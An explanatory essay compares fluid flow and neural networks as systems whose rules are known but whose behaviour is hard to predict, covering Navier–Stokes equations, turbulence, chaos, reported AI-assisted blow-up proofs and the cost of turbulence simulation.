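# Known equations, unpredictable behaviour: whether fluids and neural networks can be called understood

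## Two ways of not knowing what a system will do

Some systems follow rules that people have written down in full, yet the only way to find out what they will do is to run them and watch. Flowing water is the usual example. Quanta Magazine (2026) recounts how Leonhard Euler adapted Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to liquids in the 1750s, and how Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes added viscosity, the internal friction that slows a real current, early in the next century. The resulting equations are short, but someone who knows them by heart can watch a river and have no idea where the next eddy will form.

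People now say something similar about neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators. Their builders can inspect every number inside them, but the behaviour still surprises them. Whether the two cases are alike depends on what we lack in each, which may be the computing power to work out the consequences of known rules or the theory itself.

Four words matter in these arguments, and people use them loosely. To *specify* a system is to write down its rules and its starting state, and the system is fully specified if those together determine what happens next. According to Thermopedia, an engineering reference work, the equations of a fluid do not determine a flow until someone also supplies its initial state and other conditions, such as what happens at the walls. To *predict* is to state the outcome before it happens, by any means, including brute calculation. To *explain*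 is to say why this outcome occurred rather than another. *Understanding* is the hardest of the four to define, and philosophers disagree about it, but a modest version is enough for now. Someone understands a system if they can say roughly how its behaviour would change under different conditions, without redoing the whole calculation.

Even in an ordinary setting, people can predict what a system will do without knowing why it does it. Richard Feynman described an example in *The Flow of Wet Water*, a lecture from his undergraduate physics course of the early 1960s. Oil fills the gap between two cylinders, one inside the other, and the inner one spins. Above a certain speed, the oil breaks into horizontal bands. At higher speeds the bands turn wavy, and the waves travel around the cylinder at a speed that approaches one third of the inner cylinder's own. Anyone who had measured this once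 could predict it the next time, but Feynman told his students that nobody yet knew why it should be a third.

### Missing laws and missing calculations

Computational intractability means that people know the rules, but working out the consequences takes more computation than anyone can carry out. Theoretical ignorance means that people lack the laws, concepts or explanations that would account for a behaviour, and no amount of computation would supply them. Whether anyone knows the laws and whether anyone can calculate the outcome are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

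| | Outcome within reach of calculation | Outcome out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Laws known** | Planetary orbits | Turbulent flow |
| **Laws unknown** | Spectral lines of hydrogen in 1885 | Spectral lines of oxygen and carbon in 1885 |

Orbits can be predicted from known equations by calculations that are long but that a person can finish. In his *Essay on probabilities*, the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace describes how Edmond Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one object and predicted its return for late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how much the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path. After "immense calculations" he put its closest approach to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759, and according to Laplace, observation confirmed his prediction.

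With turbulent flow, the irregular, swirling motion of most fast-moving fluids, the law is just as secure and the calculation is the trouble. Swinney and Gollub (1978), in *The transition to turbulence*, called the change from smooth to turbulent flow an enigma even though its equations of motion were well known, and blamed the intractability of those equations. The problem isn't confined to exotic flows. Bhāvanā's *Fluid Mathematics* gives the example of the pressure drop along a kitchen water pipe, a figure that engineers know from experience and not from reasoning. (What a computer can do about this, and at what price, is a matter of its own.)

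The reverse case takes more explaining, since it sounds odd that anyone could calculate an outcome without knowing the law behind it. Hot hydrogen gives off light only at certain sharp wavelengths, its spectral lines. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found that a single formula reproduced the four lines that Anders Ångström had measured most exactly:

λ = h · m² / (m² − 4), with h = 364.56 nanometres and m = 3, 4, 5, 6

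For m = 3 the formula gives 656.208 nanometres, against Ångström's 656.210. None of the four calculated wavelengths was off by more than about one part in 40,000. Balmer then put in m = 7 and got a fifth line at 396.965 nanometres. He knew of no such line and suspected that the formula might not hold generally. A colleague, Eduard Hagenbach, told him that Hermann Vogel and William Huggins had already measured further hydrogen lines in the violet and ultraviolet. Vogel's value for the fifth was 396.9 nanometres.

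Balmer could predict these wavelengths very well, but he could not explain why hydrogen gives off light at them or what the whole number m counted, and faster arithmetic in 1885 would not have told him. He died in 1898, according to the Linda Hall Library's sketch of his life, before Niels Bohr gave the formula a physical meaning. In Bohr's 1913 model, an electron can occupy only certain orbits, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an atom gives off light when its electron drops from one to another. Balmer's m is the number of the orbit the electron leaves, and the 4 in his formula is the square of 2, the number of the orbit where it lands. Bohr could also calculate the formula's constant, which Balmer had fitted to the data, from more basic quantities such as the electron's charge and mass.

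Balmer had neither a law nor a formula for oxygen and carbon. He reported "great difficulties" in finding the constants that would correspond to h for such elements, and thought guessing would be useless without far more exact measurements.

### Laplace in 1814, Dirac in 1929

In the 1814 essay that also tells the story of the comet, Laplace asked his readers to imagine an intelligence that knew, at one instant, all the forces at work in nature and the position of everything in it. If it were also vast enough to analyse this data, it could describe the motions of the largest bodies and the lightest atom in one formula, and nothing would be uncertain to it, past or future. He added that a single molecule of air follows a path just as definite as a planet's, and that the only difference comes from our ignorance.

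The philosopher Rom Harré, in a text on Laplace hosted by the University of Hong Kong, says that Laplace saw ignorance of initial conditions as the only obstacle to complete knowledge. That seems too narrow, because the intelligence Laplace imagines must know the forces as well as the positions, and he separately requires that it be able to do the calculations. He uses the word "ignorance" for the lack of any of these.

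Harré is right, though, that the starting state matters. Nobody has measured the velocity of the water at every point of a real river, so a real river, unlike a simulated one, is not strictly a fully specified system. Missing data is a different problem from missing laws or missing computing power, and predicting a real river involves both missing data and a difficult calculation.

By 1929 quantum mechanics had replaced Bohr's model, and physicists had met some of Laplace's requirements but not all. In a passage from the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*, reproduced by the University of Rochester, Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind a large part of physics and all of chemistry were completely known. The only difficulty, he wrote, was that applying them exactly led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". He thought physicists should look for approximate methods that would explain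 the main features of complex atoms without too much computation.

In 1885 physicists had neither the law behind oxygen's spectrum nor a way to calculate it. By Dirac's time they had the law but could not solve the equations, so oxygen belonged in the same box of the table as turbulent flow. Hydrogen has only one electron, which makes its equations solvable, so it belonged with the planets. A system's place in the table can change because it depends on what people know and can compute at the time. Dirac was also asking for an *explanation* of the main features, which a machine that printed out every wavelength would not automatically provide.

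### The equations of water

For a fluid such as water, which hardly compresses, the Navier–Stokes equations are:

ρ ( ∂**u**/∂t + (**u**·∇)**u** ) = −∇p + μ∇²**u** + **F**

∇·**u** = 0

The symbol **u** is the velocity of the fluid, which varies with place and time. The upper line is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, with mass (written as the density ρ) times acceleration on the left and forces on the right. The acceleration has two parts. The first, ∂**u**/∂t, is the change in velocity at a fixed point, as when a whole river speeds up after rain. The second, (**u**·∇)**u**, is the change in a parcel's velocity as it moves to where the flow is faster or slower, as when water enters a narrow channel. This second term multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change across space, which makes the equations nonlinear. Adding two solutions therefore does not generally give a third,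 and the usual methods for building complicated solutions from simple ones fail.

On the right, −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low. The term μ∇²**u** is the viscous force, which drags each parcel of fluid towards the average velocity of its neighbours and so smooths out differences in velocity; μ measures how sticky the fluid is. **F** covers forces such as gravity that act throughout the fluid. The lower line is conservation of mass for an incompressible fluid, which means that as much fluid flows into any small region as flows out.

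A specification also needs a rule for the fluid's boundaries. Experiments show that all ordinary fluids have exactly zero velocity relative to a solid surface at that surface. Feynman's evidence is the fine dust that stays on a fan blade however long the fan runs.

The density, the viscosity, the speed of the stream and the size of the obstacle look like four separate things to vary. If one measures every length in units of the obstacle's width and every speed in units of the stream's, all four collapse into one number, the Reynolds number:

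Re = U L / ν

Here U is the speed, L the size, and ν the viscosity divided by the density. For water at 20 °C, ν is about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second. A bridge post 0.1 metres thick in a current of 1 metre per second therefore has a Reynolds number of 1 × 0.1 / 10⁻⁶, or 100,000. For air, ν is about fifteen times larger, so a wind of 15 metres per second past the same post gives the same Reynolds number and the same pattern of flow. Engineers rely on this when they test a small model of an aeroplane in a wind tunnel.

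When only the Reynolds number changes, the same equations produce flow patterns that nobody would guess from reading them. *The Flow of Wet Water* describes the flow past a long cylinder. Below a Reynolds number of 1, the fluid moves steadily around the cylinder. Between about 10 and 30, a pair of vortices sits behind it. At around 40 the flow stops being steady, and vortices break away from alternate sides and drift downstream in a double row. At several hundred, irregular motion fills a thin layer of the wake and begins to spread upstream. Somewhat above 100,000, the turbulence reaches the point where the stream leaves the cylinder's surface, and the drag drops so sharply that, over a certain range, a faster current pushes less hard. The post in the river is close to that threshold.

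Feynman saw no reason to think that the equations lacked any terms. The difficulty in his day was that mathematicians could analyse them only at very small Reynolds numbers. This is computational intractability, and it supports the place of turbulence in the table. But at the end of the lecture he also asked for a way of "understanding the qualitative content of equations", so that a person could look at them and see that they lead to bands and spirals. Knowing the laws does not guarantee this understanding, and computing the flow may not provide it either. The table sorts cases only by whether anyone knows the *laws*, but theoretical ignorance also covers missing concepts and explanations, so people can still be ignorant in this wider sense about a system in the top row.

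### A neural network, written out

A neural network is also a list of rules, though a much longer one. In its basic step, it multiplies input numbers by stored numbers, called weights, and adds the results. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2. It then applies a fixed rule, such as replacing any negative number with zero, and passes the result on. Many of these steps side by side form a layer, and each layer's results feed into the next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. In a language model, the input is text turned into numbers, and the output is a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The program picks one, usually with a little randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The system is fully specified once the weights, the input and the random choices are recorded.

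No person chooses the weights. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values, gives the network a piece of text, and measures how badly it predicted the next token. Calculus then gives, for each weight w, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error E, and the training program moves every weight a little that way:

w → w − η · ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and engineers repeat it over enormous quantities of text. The writer SE Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, draws the line here. People understand the matrices of weights, the training method and the objective, because somebody had to write the code for them. They mostly don't understand what training leaves behind in the weights. Gyges knows that a chatbot wrote a poem about bees because he asked for one, but not how the matrices produced it, and he compares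 this with knowing that rivers are made of water.

The river comparison is apt up to a point, but the table puts the two systems in different boxes. A chatbot produces its next word in a fraction of a second, so for any one input we know the laws and can compute the outcome. The network therefore belongs with planetary orbits, not turbulence. Some computational intractability remains, because nobody could run the network on every input that people might type. But Gyges is puzzled by a single output, the poem, which he already has but can't explain.

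In January 2026 the mathematician Tom Crawford, whose doctorate was on the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations, made the comparison starting from fluids. He argued on his site Tom Rocks Maths, and at greater length in *New Scientist*, that people use the equations daily for rockets, drug design and climate science without really understanding them. He thinks many machine-learning algorithms are similar, in that engineers set them up, write the code that trains them and look at the output, but what happens in between is a "black box". He adds, however, that mathematicians have a better idea of what goes on inside the equations than inside many machine-learning programs, and cites the success of software that simulates fluids.

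The caveat is fair, but the comparison combines two different complaints. Crawford says mathematicians don't understand why the equations "break" and give nonsense in certain situations. That leads to the question of whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, on which OpenAI claimed a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), eight months after his article. The complaint about chatbots is that people still cannot say what procedure the steps of the arithmetic add up to, even though the arithmetic runs without breaking down and every step is open to inspection. For fluids, the closer parallel is Feynman's wish to see the bands and spirals in the equations, and a proof about infinite speeds would not necessarily help with that.

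## Whether the equations of fluid motion fix what a fluid does

Physicists accept the Navier–Stokes equations, but for about ninety years mathematicians could not say whether they always determine what a fluid does next. Even if they do, the equations leave out the molecules that make up a real fluid, and small errors in measuring the starting state grow. A bigger computer would not solve any of these problems.

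### Solutions that exist but may not be smooth

For the equations to fix a flow, a solution has to exist at every later time, and there has to be only one. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* recounts a partial result from 1934, when the French mathematician Jean Leray showed that rough, so-called weak solutions always exist. Roughly, a weak solution has to satisfy the equations on average over every small region, but not at every point. More precisely, if one multiplies both sides of the equations by any smooth function that vanishes outside some small region, and adds up the result over space and time, the two sides must agree. This condition makes sense even where the velocity changes so abruptly that its rate of change does not exist.

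Leray's theorem does not guarantee that these solutions are smooth, or that a given starting state leads to only one of them. Mathematicians can prove that a solution is unique for as long as it stays smooth.

A smooth flow could end in blow-up, in which its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. Conservation of energy does not rule this out. The kinetic energy of a whirl of radius r and speed U is roughly proportional to U²r³, so if the whirl shrinks to a hundredth of its radius while its speed rises a hundredfold, its energy falls to a hundredth. In three dimensions, the total energy is the main quantity that mathematicians can bound, and that bound does not rule out a flow concentrating into ever smaller and faster whirls. Mathematicians proved decades ago that two-dimensional flows stay smooth.

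In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling the question in three dimensions. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description, which lists four statements, A to D. A proof of any one of them would qualify for the prize.

| | Fluid fills all of space | Flow repeats like wallpaper |
|---|---|---|
| **Every smooth start stays smooth, with no outside force** | A | B |
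| **Some smooth start breaks down, with an outside force allowed** | C | D |

The force in C and D has to be smooth, because an infinite force could produce an infinite speed. C does not contradict A, because the two rows treat the force differently. Both would be true if fluids stayed smooth without a force and only some special kind of force could make them lose that smoothness.

### The claim of September 2026

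On 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a blow-up. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, the company claimed both C and D, for a fluid that begins at rest. About 10,000 AI agents, copies of an unreleased model working in parallel and exchanging messages, reached the result in around 88 hours. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* reports that another 17 hours went into formalising and verifying the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. The written proof is 165 pages long.

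*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) states the theorem that, for every viscosity, however large, some smooth force makes the velocity grow without limit as time t approaches 1. The force acts only within a bounded region and stays smooth even at blow-up, and the kinetic energy stays finite. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis, and the vortex's core shrinks as it speeds up.

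For any flow of an incompressible fluid, even one whose velocity becomes infinite, we can find a force that would produce it by putting the flow into the Navier–Stokes equations and solving for **F**. But the force normally becomes infinite along with the velocity, which proves nothing. The hard part is keeping the force smooth.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, credits the basic strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build a flow in stages. At each stage they add a correction that varies rapidly in space and makes the flow more violent near the blow-up time, but barely changes the force. If the corrections vary more and more rapidly from one stage to the next, the velocity can become infinite in the limit while the force remains smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic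 used a variant of this on three simpler fluid equations, with heavy help from AI, and released their results hours before OpenAI's announcement. (Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their work, and OpenAI denied it.)

Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote OpenAI's argument so that other mathematicians could follow it, in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* and a second part two months later. They start from a whirl about an axis that keeps roughly the same shape as it shrinks. This whirl does not quite satisfy the equations, and the mismatch has two parts. One fades so quickly as t approaches 1 that a smooth force can supply it. The other is singular, and the proof cancels it by adding small, rapidly oscillating pulses to the flow.

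The pulses work because of the nonlinear term, in which the velocity multiplies its own rate of change. An oscillation such as sin x averages to zero, but its square averages to one half. The pulses therefore carry momentum on average even though their average velocity is zero, and arranging them correctly cancels the unwanted part of the mismatch. Adding them creates further errors, but successive corrections reduce what is left to a smooth force without undoing the growth in speed.

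Even with Lean, people have to do part of the work of checking the proof. The software confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and somebody has to confirm that this statement is the real problem, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the proof Lean had checked was not the proof in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks that the code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Lean's check therefore supports the theorem, but not the argument in the 165 pages that people had been reading. Lei and Ren's version partly makes up for this by setting out the written argument in a form that specialists can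 examine.

The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", and promised an unhurried review. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians before it will consider a prize. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. C and D look very likely to be true, though the formal process is far from complete.

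Tao was lukewarm about pursuing such results. He thought solving a problem like this was a proxy for the actual goal of understanding how the equations behave. A computer-certified proof that nobody can explain does not achieve that goal, much as Feynman still wanted to know why a measured wave speed was a third.

### Blow-up with no outside force

Many specialists were unimpressed for another reason. The journalist Joseph Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most of them think of the problem without a force and regard the force in C and D as a loophole. They want to know whether a fluid can break down through its own motion. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but that "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not."

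Córdoba defended including an external force on the grounds that every fluid we know of is under one. That is true, but gravity, the usual example, would not work here. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) notes that a fluid at rest starts to move only under a nonconservative force, meaning one that, unlike gravity, does not come from a potential. Gravity pulls the water in a glass downwards, the pressure pushes back, and the water stays still. Stirring the water takes a force that pushes around a loop, such as a spoon's, and OpenAI's construction needs an extraordinarily precise force of this kind.

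Within two weeks of the announcement, three mathematicians had posted a proof that, as Howlett reports it, OpenAI's blow-up disappears if the force is removed. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* proves that if the force is analytic in space, flows with certain properties of OpenAI's vortex stay regular at the point where the blow-up would have happened. Being analytic is a stricter condition than being smooth, because the values of an analytic function in any small region fix its values everywhere else. A smooth force can be zero outside some region and increase gradually from zero inside it, as OpenAI's does, but an analytic force can't do this unless it is zero everywhere. Zero force is analytic, so an unforced fluid cannot blow up in this particular way. Howlett concludes that the method can never settle the unforced problem. That seems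 right for flows with those properties, but the theorem does not rule out a blow-up of some other shape.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed to have found one. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes their strategy as one of the expected routes. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a computer to build an approximate flow that is discretely self-similar, meaning that it repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales and higher speeds as the blow-up time approaches. They then argued that an exact solution must exist close to the approximate one. This argument works only if the approximation is good enough, which takes a great deal of exact numerical data to show.

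Hindustan Times reports that the pair did not release that data, which is needed to check a key step, although they promise in their 79-page paper to release it later. There is a Lean version of about 600,000 lines, but *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it assumes the numerical profile exists. Tao says the write-up still needs work before it is a proper, professionally written proof. By late November, nobody outside the team had reported checking the proof.

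The unforced case therefore remains open for now, although there is a serious claim to have settled it. If that claim holds up, A and B are false, and the equations can fail even when no external force acts on the fluid.

### What infinite speed means for water

Water never moves infinitely fast. A real vortex that kept speeding up would first reach the speed of sound in water, about 1,500 metres per second, where water compresses noticeably and the condition ∇·**u** = 0 no longer holds. If the vortex's core shrank to nearly the size of a molecule, the velocity of the fluid at a point would also no longer be well defined. A blow-up shows that the incompressible equations cannot completely describe every flow they apply to, but it doesn't show what water would do instead.

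Blow-up also has little to do with why rivers are hard to predict, since the eddies behind the bridge post are irregular without anything becoming infinite. No one knows how a fluid would behave under an imperfect copy of OpenAI's force. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* shows how to alter the flow slightly and adjust the force to match, which gives a family of flows that blow up, each under its own force. It does not show that a slightly disturbed flow would still blow up if the force stayed the same, and real flows are always slightly disturbed.

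Until the blow-up, the flow is smooth and unique, so the equations and the starting state determine it. Afterwards a weak solution may continue, but the equations may allow several. Then the equations and the starting state would no longer determine what happens next.

### Heat in the smallest eddies

The equations treat a fluid as continuous, and their pressure and viscosity stand for the average effect of an enormous number of molecular collisions. Averages over fewer molecules fluctuate more. The jostling that comes with heat gives any small parcel of fluid a random velocity of about

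v = √( k T / m )

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T the absolute temperature and m the mass of the parcel. In a breeze near the ground, the smallest eddies might be half a millimetre across and move at about 3 centimetres per second. A cube of air of that size has a mass of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms, so at room temperature v comes to some 5 millionths of a metre per second, about six thousand times slower than the eddy. That looks safe to ignore.

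Below this size, however, the random velocity rises while the turbulent velocity falls. A cube a tenth as wide has a thousandth of the mass, and its random velocity is about 32 times larger. Viscosity smooths out the turbulent motion so strongly that its energy falls off exponentially at smaller scales. In *Dissipation-range fluid turbulence and thermal noise* (2022), Dmytro Bandak, Nigel Goldenfeld, Alexei Mailybaev and Gregory Eyink calculated the size at which the two velocities are equal. They put it at about the size of the smallest eddies. Physicists had tended to assume that the ordinary equations hold almost down to the distance a molecule travels between collisions, which is thousands of times smaller and in air is less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre.

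They concluded that the standard equations are inadequate at these scales, and that a version with an added random stress describes a real fluid better. The physicists Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz had proposed that version decades earlier. They supported the estimate with simulations of a shell model, which represents the fluid as a short chain of numbers, a few for each size of eddy, with each size interacting only with its neighbours. A shell model reproduces many statistics of turbulence with little computation, but it greatly simplifies the Navier–Stokes equations and cannot by itself confirm the result for a real flow.

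With the random term included, the rules and the starting state no longer fix a single outcome. The randomness comes from using a coarse-grained description, which keeps a few large-scale quantities and leaves out the individual molecules. It does not reflect a gap in theory, because physicists know how molecules collide. Laplace's intelligence would follow every molecule and need no random term. Whether the randomness matters for large eddies depends on how fast small disturbances grow.

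### A thousandfold better measurement of a double pendulum

A double pendulum consists of one rod hanging from a pivot and a second rod hanging from the end of the first. Newton's laws give its equations, nothing in them becomes infinite, and a laptop can solve them faster than the pendulum moves. Yet if someone lifts it high and releases it twice from almost the same position, the two motions soon have nothing in common. While the difference between them is small, it grows on average as

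δ(t) = δ₀ · exp(λt)

where δ₀ is the difference at the start and λ measures how quickly errors grow. Suppose that λ is 5 per second, and that a forecast is useless once the error in an angle reaches 10 degrees. Setting δ(t) to 10 degrees and solving for the time gives the predictability horizon, beyond which the forecast fails:

T = (1/λ) · ln(10° / δ₀)

| Error in the starting angle | Predictability horizon |
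|---|---|
| 0.1° | 0.92 seconds |
| 0.0001° | 2.30 seconds |
| 0.0000001° | 3.68 seconds |

Each thousandfold improvement in the measurement adds ln(1000)/5, or 1.38 seconds, however good the measurement was before. On a 20-centimetre rod, the error in the bottom row moves the tip by about a third of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom. Ten more seconds would require an error e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times smaller.

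Predicting a fluid's motion far ahead is hopeless in practice. But the equations set no limit in principle on how long a prediction can hold, because some finite accuracy would be enough for any given length of time.

### Lorenz's argument about many sizes of eddy

The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that fluids can be harder to predict than a pendulum. In a pendulum, errors grow at one typical rate. A turbulent flow has eddies of many sizes, and the smaller ones turn over faster. An error too small to disturb the large eddies directly will first spoil the forecast of the smallest eddies, then the next size up, and so on. Measuring smaller eddies adds steps to the start of this process, but those steps take the least time.

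Some invented numbers for the weather show what this does. Suppose the largest eddies are 1,000 kilometres across, and an error takes two days to spread to them from eddies half that size. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy's speed is proportional to the cube root of its size. The time it takes to turn over, its size divided by its speed, is then proportional to the size raised to the power 2/3. Halving the size multiplies this time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If errors spread at the same pace as eddies turn over, the whole climb, starting from infinitely small eddies, takes

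T = 2 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = 2 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 5.4 days

Instruments that measured every eddy larger than a kilometre would give nearly all of those 5.4 days. Measuring every eddy larger than a metre would add about 76 minutes, and perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add another 45 seconds.

Lorenz calculated how long motions of different sizes stay predictable, using a simplified model that tracked the average error at each scale in a system with about the extent and energy of the Earth's atmosphere. Motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days and the largest motions for a few weeks. He proposed that an observer could not tell such a system from one in which chance played a part, even though its equations are deterministic.

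The result depends on how the flow's energy is spread over eddies of different sizes. If an eddy's speed were proportional to its size rather than to the cube root of its size, eddies of every size would take the same time to turn over. Every term in the sum would be two days, so the sum would be infinite, and better instruments would keep extending the forecast, as they do for the pendulum. Lorenz found a finite limit only when the energy does not fall off too steeply towards small eddies.

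Viscosity also complicates the argument, because it sets a smallest size for the eddies in a real fluid. Below that size, errors grow at a roughly fixed rate, much as they do in the pendulum. A thousandfold better measurement therefore extends the prediction by a fixed time, so the limit is not strictly absolute. But the extra time is tiny. The half-millimetre eddies in the breeze turn over in about a sixtieth of a second, and if errors grow by a factor of e in that time, a thousandfold improvement adds only a little over a tenth of a second.

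Even if the initial state were measured perfectly, thermal noise would keep introducing errors at the smallest scales. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence in a few eddy turnover times* (2024), by the same four physicists, tracks these errors to larger scales in a shell model. The errors reached the largest eddies within a few of those eddies' turnover times, with no other disturbance present.

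Spontaneous stochasticity means that the outcome stays random even in the limit where the viscosity and the noise both go to zero. In ordinary chaos, such as the pendulum's, removing the noise leaves one definite motion. Here a range of possible flows remains, each with a probability. The four found that these probabilities did not depend on the details of the noise, so the statistics are predictable even though no single flow is. They conjectured that the same is true of real turbulence, but this has yet to be confirmed with the full Navier–Stokes equations.

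### Cost, measurement and the equations

Someone who simulates a turbulent flow on a computer knows its starting state exactly. If they still cannot predict what the flow will do, it is because the calculation requires too much computation. The double pendulum requires very little, and forecasts of its motion fail because its starting state cannot be measured precisely enough.

The failure to predict tomorrow's eddies in a real river is harder to attribute to a single cause. The forecast fails because of small errors in the starting state, but if Lorenz is right, better instruments would hardly help, because of how the equations link large eddies to small ones. The equations themselves fail only where a smooth solution ceases to exist, which so far has required a contrived force, and at the scale of the smallest eddies, where they leave out molecular noise.

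None of this explains why the average drag on the bridge post or the pressure drop along a kitchen pipe is hard to predict. Both are averages over a great many eddies, and they come out the same whichever eddy forms next. If engineers still have to measure them, it must be because the calculation takes too much computation or because there is no theory that would make it unnecessary.

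## What it costs to compute a turbulent flow, and what the computation leaves unexplained

Water flowing at one metre per second through a kitchen pipe one centimetre wide has a Reynolds number of 10,000. Air flowing at 75 metres per second over an aeroplane wing that measures two metres from front to back has a Reynolds number of 10 million. An engineer wants to know the average pressure drop along the pipe or the average drag on the wing. A direct numerical simulation would calculate either one by solving the Navier–Stokes equations on a grid fine enough to capture the smallest eddies, with no added model of the turbulence. Computers can do this for the pipe but not for the wing, because the flow over the wing has a much wider range of eddy sizes.

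### The cube of the Reynolds number

Viscosity turns motion into heat mostly in the smallest eddies. The energy comes from the largest ones, which break up into smaller eddies, which break up in turn. Large eddies of speed U and size L hold roughly U² of energy per kilogram, and they pass most of it on in the time they take to turn over, L/U. So each kilogram of fluid loses energy at a rate of about

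ε = U² / (L/U) = U³/L

Oddly, this formula does not include viscosity, even though the process ends in friction. In a less viscous fluid, the energy passes down to smaller eddies before friction dissipates it.

The size of the smallest eddies, η, should depend only on how fast energy arrives and how viscous the fluid is. The viscosity ν has units of m²/s and ε has units of m²/s³, and only one combination of the two is a length:

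η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4)

Replacing ε with U³/L gives the range of sizes in the flow:

L/η = (UL/ν)^(3/4) = Re^(3/4)

If the grid points are spaced about η apart, the grid needs Re^(3/4) points along each edge, and Re^(9/4) in a cube. The time steps must also be small, because the calculation becomes unstable if the fluid crosses much more than one grid cell per step. Following the flow for one turnover of the largest eddies therefore takes Re^(3/4) steps. The total work is the number of points times the number of steps, or Re³.

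| | Kitchen pipe, Re = 10⁴ | Wing, Re = 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eddy ÷ smallest eddy | 1,000 | 178,000 |
| Grid points | 10⁹ | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Time steps per turnover | 1,000 | 178,000 |
| Points × steps | 10¹² | 10²¹ |

The wing's Reynolds number is a thousand times the pipe's, and simulating its flow takes a billion times as much computation. If computers doubled in power every two years, the wing simulation would become possible sixty years after the pipe simulation.

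### 35 trillion grid points

These are power laws, and they leave out constant factors. The largest simulations give an idea of how big those factors are.

In 1972 Steven Orszag and G. S. Patterson ran the first direct simulations of three-dimensional turbulence, on a cube with 32 points along each edge, or 32,768 in all. In 2025 a group led by P. K. Yeung of Georgia Tech published results from a cube with 32,768 points along each edge, or about 35 trillion in all. The simulation ran on Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier supercomputer and is the largest direct simulation of turbulence so far, according to the laboratory's *The New Frontier of Fluid Turbulence Simulations* (2026). The previous record simulation had 18,432 points along each edge, and less than a fifth as many points in total.

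The laboratory gives the Reynolds number as 2,500, using a definition common among specialists that is based on a length between the sizes of the largest and smallest eddies. Calculated from the speed and size of the large eddies, as above, it is about 190,000. That is roughly twice the figure for the bridge post in the river, although the post's figure is based on the speed of the stream and the width of the post. At 190,000, the power law gives about 0.75 trillion grid points. The real grid had almost fifty times as many, mainly because the cube was several large eddies wide. Compared with this simulation, one at a Reynolds number of 10 million would need about 7,500 times as many points and 150,000 times as much work.

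Even at 190,000, Yeung's group did not have enough computer time for a full-length run. *GPU-enabled extreme-scale turbulence simulations* (Yeung, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that one time step took 12 to 13 seconds on 4,096 of Frontier's 9,408 nodes. One turnover of the largest eddies takes about 300,000 steps, so a run of ten turnovers would occupy nearly half the machine for well over a year. The group instead ran long simulations on coarser grids, refined the grid for short bursts, and averaged over the bursts. This works for the smallest eddies, which adjust to a finer grid almost at once, but it is less suitable for anything that develops slowly.

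Some simulations have more grid points. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes a simulation of 1,500 rocket engines and their exhaust plumes with over 100 trillion points, and insideHPC's *Frontier Exascale CFD Methodology Gets Gordon Bell Nomination* (2025) reports a later one of 33 engines with over 200 trillion. But the gases in these simulations compress, which makes the problem very different, and even a grid with a great many points can be too coarse to capture the flow's smallest eddies.

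In *Strategies for turbulence modelling and simulations* (2000), the aerodynamicist Philippe Spalart estimated that computing the flow around a whole airliner would take 10¹⁶ grid points and about 50 million time steps. Assuming that computing power grew fivefold every five years, he expected such a run to become possible around 2080, and then only as a showpiece. The largest grid used so far is still about 280 times too small. Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa write in *One important step to solve turbulence* (2025) that computing the airflow around a plane would take the best supercomputers many years and a prohibitive amount of memory.

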